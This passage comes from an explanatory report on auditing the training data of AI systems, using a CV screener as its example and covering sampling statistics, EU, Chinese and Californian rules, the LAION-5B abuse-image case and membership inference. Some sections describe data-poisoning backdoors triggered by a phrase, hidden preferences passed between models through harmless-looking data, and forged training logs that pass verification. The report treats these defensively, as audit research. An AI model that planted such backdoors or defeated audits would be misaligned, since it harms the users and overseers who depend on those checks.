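But the method, which dates from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work at Bletchley Park, makes demanding assumptions. As *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains, the usual formulation treats the records as a random sample from one unknown distribution. The next applicant has to come from that distribution too, which here means the same mix of American and German firms in the same years. Applicants in Singapore come from another distribution, with different qualifications and employers. The share of them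 with unseen combinations could be 5% or 90%, and the auditor would still count 12,000 in the old file.

Repeat applications can make the estimate too low. If everybody had applied twice with the same CV, no combination of characteristics would occur only once, and the estimate would be zero however many kinds of applicant were missing. The auditor should therefore remove duplicates first. The estimate also depends on which characteristics the auditor chooses, because with enough detail every CV is unique and the estimate rises to 100%.

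An average can also hide differences between groups. If 3,000 of the 12,000 one-off combinations come from the 20,000 applicants over 60, the estimate for that group is 15%, compared with about 0.9% for everyone else.

For Singapore, it would be better to collect local data. An auditor could take a random sample of 400 recent applications from the employer's office there and check whether each applicant's combination appears in the training file. If 100 are missing, the rate is about 25%, give or take four points. A missing combination is only a warning that the model may misjudge an applicant. The model may still score that person sensibly by drawing on similar applicants, and it may misjudge someone whose combination is common.

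### Checking the labels

The auditor also needs to know whether the labels are right. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the test sets of ten datasets widely used to compare models. Their software flagged labels that a trained model confidently contradicted, and paid workers who checked them found that about half were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Correcting the labels could move a smaller model ahead of a larger one that had outranked it.

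Those datasets are now old, but newer tools have trouble with one of the same faults. Jung and colleagues tested their quality scores, which run from 0 to 1, by deliberately damaging a 1,000-row table of hospital data. Typing errors in half the values of a column lowered a score based on lists of permitted values by 0.488. When they instead swapped values within a column, so that every entry was still permitted, that score fell by only 0.004, while a score that used a large language model to judge each value against the rest of its row fell by 0.567.

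A label changed from "invited" to "rejected" is still a permitted value, so a simple check will miss the change. A language model may not do much better, because nothing in a CV shows whether a particular recruiter invited the applicant. By contrast, the other columns in a row about a hospital may show that the city is wrong.

The auditor can instead draw 500 applications at random and compare each label with the email that the firm sent. If 15 labels are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. A random sample of this size suits common faults, but rare harmful content in a very large dataset needs other methods. The emails show whether a recruiter invited somebody, but not whether the recruiter should have. Two experienced recruiters could reread the CVs and disagree with the original choice for good reasons, and the auditor would have no correct answer to judge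 them against.

### Error rates for small groups

Counting records does not reveal how the model treats people, so auditors also test it on applications that it did not see in training and compare error rates between groups. Suppose 60 of the test applications come from people who disclosed a disability, and the system disagrees with the recruiters' decision on 12 of them. The error rate is 20%. The usual 95% margin, for a random sample, is

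1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.10, or about 10 percentage points.

The true error rate for disabled applicants could plausibly lie anywhere from 10% to 30%. If the system errs on 15% of other applicants, the auditor cannot tell whether it treats disabled applicants worse, the same or slightly better. The auditor could truthfully report finding no significant difference, and a careless reader could take that as good news. Cutting the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 1,540 disabled applicants, more than many employers see in several years.

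If the 60 volunteered the information, they may also differ from disabled applicants who kept quiet, and the formula takes no account of that.

When the labels are past decisions, error rates measure only how often a model disagrees with those decisions. If recruiters used to reject good candidates because of a disability, a model that copies them will have a low error rate. New York City's law on hiring tools uses a different measure, which compares the rates at which groups are selected or score above the median.

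### The people nobody hired

Employers want to know which applicants will do the job well, but they can observe job performance only for the people they hire. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the 80 firms hired 30,000 of the 1,000,000 applicants, and 24,000 of those did well. The success rate among those hired is 80%, but they make up only 3% of applicants. The data are compatible with a success rate for all applicants anywhere from 2.4%, if none of the other 970,000 would have done well, to 99.4%, if all of them would have.

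Counting empty cells or records cannot narrow that range. A table of invitations has no empty cells, and neither does a table of performance reviews that includes only employees. Collecting another million applications under the same hiring policy would add more rejected applicants whose performance nobody saw.

Rejected applicants might not have performed like employees with similar CVs, because recruiters also see information that isn't in the file. For example, they may have hired a few people without degrees because former colleagues recommended them warmly. If those people did well, that is weak evidence about applicants without degrees whom nobody recommended. If the recruiters were wrong to reject the other applicants without degrees, the model would also have few examples from which to learn this.

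An employer can get some of the missing evidence by, for example, picking 300 applicants at random from below the cut-off, giving them the same work test as those above it, and comparing the results. Hiring some of them would provide better evidence but would cost more and carry more risk. An auditor can check whether anybody has done this. Article 10 also requires data practices to cover assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, so the auditor can ask where the provider has justified using "invited to interview" as a stand-in for "suitable".

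### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare error rates by ethnic origin, an auditor must know or infer people's ethnic origin. CVs often omit it, and EU data-protection law treats it as a special category of personal data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can test the employer's claim about women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

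A paragraph in Article 10 of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers' actions can also cause bias. Providers can already use the permission to prepare for the high-risk rules.

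The processing must still be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Whoever holds the sensitive data must limit their re-use, secure them with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and record why other data would not suffice. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

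Two of these safeguards could hinder an independent audit. Article 4a does not specify whether an outside auditor counts as another party, so a cautious provider might run the auditor's program itself and hand over only the totals, which would leave the auditor relying on the provider. Once the provider has deleted the data, a second auditor cannot repeat the test. Both safeguards protect applicants, who have reason to worry about a hiring firm that keeps a list of their ethnic origins.

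Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. Article 4a does not require deployers to test for bias, nor does it require such tests for systems that are not high-risk.

### The case for auditing the data

Despite these limits, auditing the data is still useful alongside testing the finished system, because an audit can find faults before they harm anyone. Showing that data are inadequate is also often much easier than showing that they are adequate. For example, an auditor can discover that the file has no Singaporean applicants before anyone in Singapore loses an interview. That finding is hard to dispute, since a second auditor checking the same file would get the same result.

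Such an audit can also show the provider what data to collect. Asudeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a small set of additional records to close the gaps. For the criminal records, they set it to ignore people of unknown marital status and under-20s who were not single, and to cover every remaining pair of characteristics. The result was five profiles, including widowed Hispanic people aged between 20 and 40. The provider of the CV screener could do the same for the jobs and places it serves. Until local data are available, the employer can have recruiters in Singapore read every CV themselves.

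## Can an audit rule out harmful material in a very large training set?

Auditors also look for material that should not be in the data, such as illegal images, private records, or documents planted to make a model misbehave. Reading everything is rarely practical. One person spending a minute on each of the CV screener's 1,000,000 training applications would need about eight years of full-time work.

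Suppose the provider adds a language model, trained on a billion web documents, to summarise the CVs. An auditor can estimate an upper limit on the share of those documents that are harmful, and can search for particular kinds of harmful material. Neither method can rule out harmful material altogether, and a few hundred planted documents may be enough to change how a model behaves.

### Samples, keywords and classifiers

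The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of the documents. Readers can recognise problems that nobody thought to list in advance, but they can read only a few thousand documents.

A keyword filter searches every document for words on a list. It is fast and takes little compute, but it misses harmful text that uses other words. It also flags harmless text that contains listed words, so a list that includes "bomb" will flag many histories of the Second World War.

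A classifier is a model that has learned from examples that people labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new document a score, and the auditor flags documents that score above a chosen cut-off. A classifier can recognise harmful text that contains none of the listed words, but it is less reliable on material unlike its examples. If the auditor lowers the cut-off to catch more harmful documents, the classifier will also flag more harmless ones.

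### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor reads a random sample and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the documents is bad, each document drawn has a chance of 1 − *p* of being good, so a sample of *n* documents is entirely clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would still turn up one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

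*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a random sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful share of the whole dataset is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a clean sample of 4,000, the limit is 0.075%, or up to 750,000 harmful documents in a billion. The size of the dataset hardly affects the percentage, so a clean sample of 4,000 job applications would give the same limit, or up to 750 applications in a file of 1,000,000.

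The rule assumes that readers recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1.5 million bad documents in a billion.

### China's prescribed audit

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out an inspection of this kind in detail. Companies use it to assess their services when they file them with the authorities, and they may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency.

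The document lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. The company must also use keywords, classifiers and other tools to check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

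Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps both thresholds but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, and places them in an appendix of reference methods. The appendix also describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates weekly.

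A manual sample of 4,000 documents can pass with 160 bad ones, which would suggest that about 4% of the data is bad, or 40 million documents in a billion, give or take 6 million. The test is good at detecting heavy contamination, since a dataset with 5% bad documents would pass less than one time in 300. Providers must also filter all their data before training and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". These rules can keep the quality of the data reasonably high, but they were not designed to find a handful of dangerous documents.

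One test in GB/T 45654 allows no failures. The assessor takes 100 items that the provider collected itself and checks that none came from an owner who had forbidden collection. By the rule of three, a provider could pass even if up to 3% of the data it collected came from such owners, which would be 30 million documents in a billion.

### When 250 documents are enough

Planted documents can do damage even when they make up a small share of the training data, whereas the same share of merely rude or inaccurate documents may do little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.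 They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training data.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, but the Chinese thresholds apply only to the share.

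If somebody had planted 250 documents among the billion, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 would include at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

To have a 95% chance of including a planted document, the auditor would have to sample about 12 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about a century of full-time work, and the reader would still have to recognise the planted document.

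The automated check in the Chinese rules covers far more documents. A random 10% of a billion documents would contain about 25 of the 250 planted ones, and almost certainly at least one. But they would be hard to recognise, because the keyword library has to cover political and discriminatory content, and a planted document need not contain either. Even if the tools flagged all 25, the dataset could pass with as many as 2 million flagged documents. However, GB/T 45654 separately requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

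The experiment does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial product. Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of backdoors and did not test whether backdoors planted at this stage would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The example also assumes that the pattern continues in larger datasets, because a billion documents as long as the planted ones would be more than six times the size of the largest dataset in the study. These limits don't affect the sampling arithmetic, which applies to any 250 documents that an auditor wants to find.

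### Illegal images in LAION-5B

One well-documented search for rare material examined LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, many of which outside organisations confirmed.

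LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, had already tried to filter out such images. Its filter relied partly on keywords, and David Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thought some of them were poorly chosen. He explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that "underaged" is a legal concept that an image model has not really learned to recognise.

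Thiel's own search began after an outsider sent the observatory some suspicious-looking links. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material, found no matches among them. He then used captions and the unsafe-content scores from LAION's classifier to pick out the entries most likely to be illegal. This time there were matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked them. Thiel next looked for entries whose numerical descriptions in the dataset were close to those of the confirmed images, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check. He also used another classifier to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list.

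LAION took the dataset offline at once. LAION (2024) later compared it with 16.2 million digital fingerprints of known images and links from child-protection organisations, together with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It concluded that filters alone could not reliably keep such material out of datasets this large.

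The removed links made up 0.000038% of the dataset. A random sample of 4,000 would have had about a 0.15% chance of including one of them, and an auditor would have needed a sample of nearly 8 million for a 95% chance. Manual inspection would also have raised legal problems, because researchers are not allowed to search for this material themselves. LAION was able to use the fingerprints to remove the links without opening them.

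LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to suspected material that its partner organisations knew about in July 2024. A list of known images cannot identify unknown ones, and the fingerprints LAION used match only exact copies, so the search could miss a resized version of a listed image. Before LAION did this work, Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found. LAION's search gives good reason to doubt claims of many thousands of known images, but it can't show how many unknown ones there were.

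ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements. But cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it, and Thiel had told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in those models. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommended checking future datasets against lists of known abuse images when they are collected, before anyone trains a model on them.

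### What a targeted search adds

A targeted search can find rare items by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose a classifier flags a million of the billion web documents, and these include 200 of the 250 planted ones. A random sample of 4,000 flagged documents has about a 55% chance of including a planted one, compared with 0.1% for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to sample about 15,000 flagged documents, compared with 12 million from the whole dataset.

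The auditor can then use one confirmed example to find others by searching for the same phrase, the same website or similar text, much as Thiel searched for similar images. This is much more useful than a random sample for removing harmful material.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the data may be clean or the auditor may have searched for the wrong thing. Thiel's first batch produced no matches even though the dataset contained illegal images. By contrast, a random sample in which reviewers find nothing harmful always supports an upper limit on the share of harmful material in the dataset, and that limit covers any kind of harm the reviewers can recognise.

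Auditors can roughly estimate how much a search misses by adding harmless test documents to a copy of the dataset. If the search recovers 90 out of 100, it probably finds about 90% of similar documents. But an attacker may have planted something quite unlike the test documents, and the 90% figure would then be a poor guide to whether the search would find it.

A sensible audit therefore uses both a random sample, to put an upper limit on the overall share of bad documents, and targeted searches, to look for specific dangers such as known illegal images. Its report should name the lists and tools the auditor used and give their dates. Another auditor can then check a claim such as "we found no links to images on these lists as of July 2024", but could not check the claim that "the data contain no illegal images".

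### Data that look harmless

All these methods assume that some person or program can recognise a harmful document. *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and co-authors, 2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

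An auditor could read every one of those sequences and find nothing about cats. A larger sample would not help, because no single item is bad.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* that the effect is particularly strong when teacher and student start from the same base model. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can then also move the student's parameters in the direction that gave the teacher its preference. Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but much less consistently in models whose parameters are public.

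Nief and colleagues found that the effect could be fragile. They used LoRA, a method that reduces the computation needed for training by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. In one test of a preference for wolves, the student named a wolf in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

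However, the title of their paper is slightly overstated. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) showed that a stronger variant of the effect persists when researchers train the whole model, and that it occurs in models that had seemed immune. Hatami and colleagues also found the effect in models that process images. Their student models learned only from numbers generated in a shape-counting task, yet chose the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than a comparison group.

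None of these experiments involved hiring, but the provider of the CV screener might train its language model on artificial CVs written by another model. An unwanted preference could then pass from one model to the other even if every CV looked fine. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the CVs and whether it shares a base with the model being trained. Hatami and colleagues also recommend testing the student after training, because checking the data may not be enough. The auditor could submit identical CVs under different names, using the employer's standing instructions, since the wolf experiment shows that a preference can almost disappear when the instructions change. This test could still miss a backdoor, which stays hidden until somebody enters the trigger.

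## Can anyone prove which data a model was trained on?

Auditors can learn about a model from a dataset audit only if the model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. Suppose an auditor counts 1,000,000 applications in the CV provider's file and finds nothing wrong with them. The provider may still have trained the product on those applications plus 300,000 purchased CVs from another server.

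A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. Two auditors can compare hashes to confirm that they examined the same file, but a hash does not show which file the training program opened.

An outsider can sometimes prove that a model learned from a particular record, especially if they marked the record in advance. Proving that a model did not learn from a record is much harder and always requires more than the finished model.

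### The EU's public summary

The simplest evidence is the developer's own statement about the training data. The EU and California now require one for some models. These could include the language model that summarises the CVs, but not the model that scores them.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two datasets in the middle band can therefore differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000.

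The provider must name the large public datasets it used. For web pages it collected itself, it must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, it need only say it has licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. It does not have to give the proportions of the data mixture.

A job site could therefore learn that it was one of the model's larger sources, but not which of its pages the developer used. If the site is missing from the list, it may still be among the other 90% of domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about those domains.

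The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents they found against up to 242 questions. The Swiss project Apertus scored highest. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been intended as the legally required summary, scored lowest. Its answer to whether the model was trained on public data was that Microsoft followed all relevant laws on personal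 information.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for this. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

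These grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, because the evaluators had no training data to check the answers against. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, earned an A for usefulness even though the template requires very little information about such data.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. They included developers that had not published a summary.

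### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. Developers may give sizes as ranges and need not provide a searchable list of works. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

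OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed data and user data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that copyright holders cannot tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI used their work. Orr argues that more detailed lists might not help much either, because they would not explain why a developer chose the data. That is a fair point about accountability, but a detailed list would at least contain specific claims that an auditor could test.

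xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. California's defence is partly that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, so demanding more detail would make the summaries better evidence but harder to defend in court.

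Developers may have to disclose more in a copyright lawsuit, but their disclosures may still be incomplete. In one such case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, but a judge can doubt such a list without being able to tell which issues are missing.

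### Membership inference

Outsiders can also test the model itself, by trying to work out from its responses whether a particular record was in its training data. This is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed the basic method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Models often respond differently to examples they were trained on, for instance with more confidence, so the researchers trained a second model to recognise the difference. The method worked on some models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

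Suppose a job site has published 100,000 career profiles and suspects that the maker of the CV-summarising language model trained it on some of them. A tester runs a profile through the model and records the probability it assigns to each word. A high probability proves little by itself, because a model that never saw the profile could also predict a stock phrase such as "I am a highly motivated team player".

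In a stronger test, the tester trains many reference models, some with the profile and some without it. If the suspect model's score looks more like the scores from the models trained with the profile, the tester flags the profile as a member of the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter cut-off for flagging lowers both rates.

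Training reference models takes a lot of computing power, so earlier researchers mostly tried strong membership inference attacks on small models or weak ones on large models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest attacks to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It used reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

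The attack could do better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC (area under the curve) stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen record from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The result may not apply to leading commercial models, which are much larger, but it gives little reason to trust a verdict on a single record.

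### How false positives swamp the true hits

Suppose the model's maker used 1,000 of the job site's 100,000 profiles, and the tester chooses a cut-off with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 implies a true-positive rate of about 6% at that cut-off. The test then flags

0.06 × 1,000 = 60 profiles that the maker used, and

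0.01 × 99,000 = 990 profiles that it did not.

Only 60 of the 1,050 flagged profiles, about 6%, were in the training data. A much better test, with a true-positive rate of 50%, would correctly flag 500 profiles, but the 990 flagged by mistake would still outnumber them.

For 95% of the flags to be right, the tester could make only about three false flags alongside the 60 correct ones, a false-positive rate of about one in 33,000. By the rule of three, the tester could show that the rate was this low by testing about 99,000 profiles that were certainly not in the training data and getting no false flags.

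### Why a match is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main difficulty is finding examples of how a model would behave if it had not trained on the disputed records. The owner of the data needs these examples to show a third party that the test would rarely flag the records if the model had not trained on them. But the owner doesn't know exactly what was in the training data, and cannot afford to retrain a large model without the records.

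The job site could try the test on profiles written after the developer finished collecting data. The model cannot have trained on them, but they mention newer software and job titles. If the test flags the old profiles and not the new ones, it may only be detecting the difference in age.

Another problem is that membership inference attacks often flag records that merely resemble a training record, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor who uses an attack in court to show that a company unlawfully trained on sensitive data. The company replies by showing that the attack also flags similar records that it never used. The auditor may have identified a kind of record that the model memorised, but can't say which one the company used. For example, an attack could easily flag one applicant's CV because the model was trained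 on another applicant's CV that used the same template.

Developers can still use membership inference to find out whether their models leak private records, because they know what they trained on and can measure the test's false-positive rate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this internal use from using the test to accuse a developer.

### Marked records

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One comes from canaries, records that somebody plants to test for later. For example, the job site could write 1,000 fake profiles that differ only in a random reference number, publish one chosen at random, and keep the other 999 secret. Once the model is released, the site checks the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 profiles.

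If the model has never seen the published profile, nothing distinguishes that profile from the others, and each is equally likely to come first. The probability that the published one comes first by luck is therefore

1 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

The site does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because it made the random choice itself. An ordinary membership test does not include such a random choice.

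The site could also watermark real documents. For example, it could write two equally natural versions of each of 20 profiles and toss a coin to decide which to publish. For each profile, a model trained on neither version would have a 50% chance of assigning a higher probability to the published one. It would have only about a 0.13% chance of doing so for at least 17 of the 20.

The third kind of evidence is extraction, where a tester gets the model to reproduce a passage so long or random that the model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. This shows that the model was trained on a copy of the passage, but the copy may have come from another website.

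Canaries and watermarks work only if the owner plants them before the developer collects the data. Detecting them also usually requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal, though auditors may get better access than the public. A developer may filter out strange or duplicated text, and a model trained on a canary only once may not memorize it. So a successful test can be strong evidence that the developer used the marked records, but a failed test doesn't show that the developer left them out.

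### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of records, rather than on any particular record in it. Each record may give only a faint signal, but thousands together can give a clear one. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues adapted it to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They computed several membership scores for the suspect texts and for similar texts the model had not seen. They used part of the data to learn which scores were informative and the rest to test whether the two groups' averages differed.

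Suppose the job site's published profiles score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than comparable unpublished ones. Nobody could notice that in a single profile. With 2,000 profiles in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.032,

so the gap is about three times what chance would typically produce.

Maini and colleagues could tell training data from held-out data in the Pile, a public collection of texts, with no false positives. But the Pile's creators had chosen the held-out texts at random, which few data owners do. If the job site compares its published profiles with rejected drafts, the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training. A site that withholds a random 2% of its profiles from now on can make a sound comparison later.

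Ren and colleagues (2024), cited in the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), propose another dataset-level test. It compares the model's responses to each text and to a version with the second half paraphrased, so it does not need a held-out set. However, a model may also assign a higher probability to the original wording of a text it was not trained on, so an auditor would still have to establish how often the test gives false alarms.

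### Logs of the training run

The developer knows which data it used and can keep records to convince others. In proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer keeps a log of snapshots of the model during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a verifier could use such a log. Each entry contains the model's parameters at that point, a list of the data that produced them, and anything else needed to repeat the training. The verifier starts from one snapshot, trains on the listed data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next.

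Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run. If 1% of 10,000 intervals are false, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer used forbidden data in only one interval, the chance of checking that interval falls to 3%.

The verifier has to accept a result that is only "close enough", because different chips can give slightly different answers, and cheats can exploit that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues constructed false logs that passed verification, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. A developer could also train a model on secret data before starting the log, so the verifier has to check where the first snapshot came from.

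Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed better checks that require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number used to generate the random choices made in training. This prevents the developer from trying many seeds and keeping the one that helps it cheat.

The second check relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well, for a short time, on examples it has just been trained on. If the log lists a batch of CVs just before a snapshot, the model in that snapshot should predict those CVs better than it otherwise would. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data it never used. In experiments, the checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. They may still miss a handful of secret documents, for the same reason random samples miss them.

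A developer may refuse to show its data and snapshots to a verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the developer gives the verifier only hashes and sends the full files to a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster has no permanent storage and no connection to the outside world. It runs the checks, and the verifier learns the result. Both sides still need to be able to reproduce parts of a very large training run, which is technically difficult.

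### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The developer first commits to a dataset by publishing a value such as a hash of it. It then trains the model and generates a mathematical proof that applying the stated training method to that dataset produced exactly this model. Anyone can check the proof without a trusted cluster.

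Producing the proof is slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. At 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 1,000,000 job applications would take 62,500 steps, or more than 21 months.

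Other designs are much faster. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkDL* less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size, with 64 examples per step. At one second per step, the same pass would take about four and a half hours. Proving what a small CV-scoring model was trained on might therefore be practical. But the largest language models in the backdoor experiments had 13 billion parameters, 1,300 times as many as either of these networks.

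Even a perfect proof covers only the file the developer committed to. It cannot show that the applications are genuine or that the firms had permission to share them, so someone still has to audit the file. The employer must also check that the model in the proof is the one it is using.

### Proving that a record was absent

Suppose an applicant asks the provider to delete her application, and the provider says it has done so and retrained the model. She cannot confirm this by inspecting the new model, because different datasets can produce the same model.

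Different training data can produce the same model. For example, a model might have a single parameter, *w*, which is the score it predicts for everybody and is currently 50. Each training step moves *w* by one-tenth of the average difference between the scores in a batch of examples and *w*. A batch with scores of 40 and 80 gives differences of −10 and +30, which average +10, so *w* moves from 50 to 51. A batch with scores of 55 and 65 gives differences of +5 and +15, which also average +10, so it would also move *w* from 50 to 51. Someone who sees only the final value cannot tell which batch was used.

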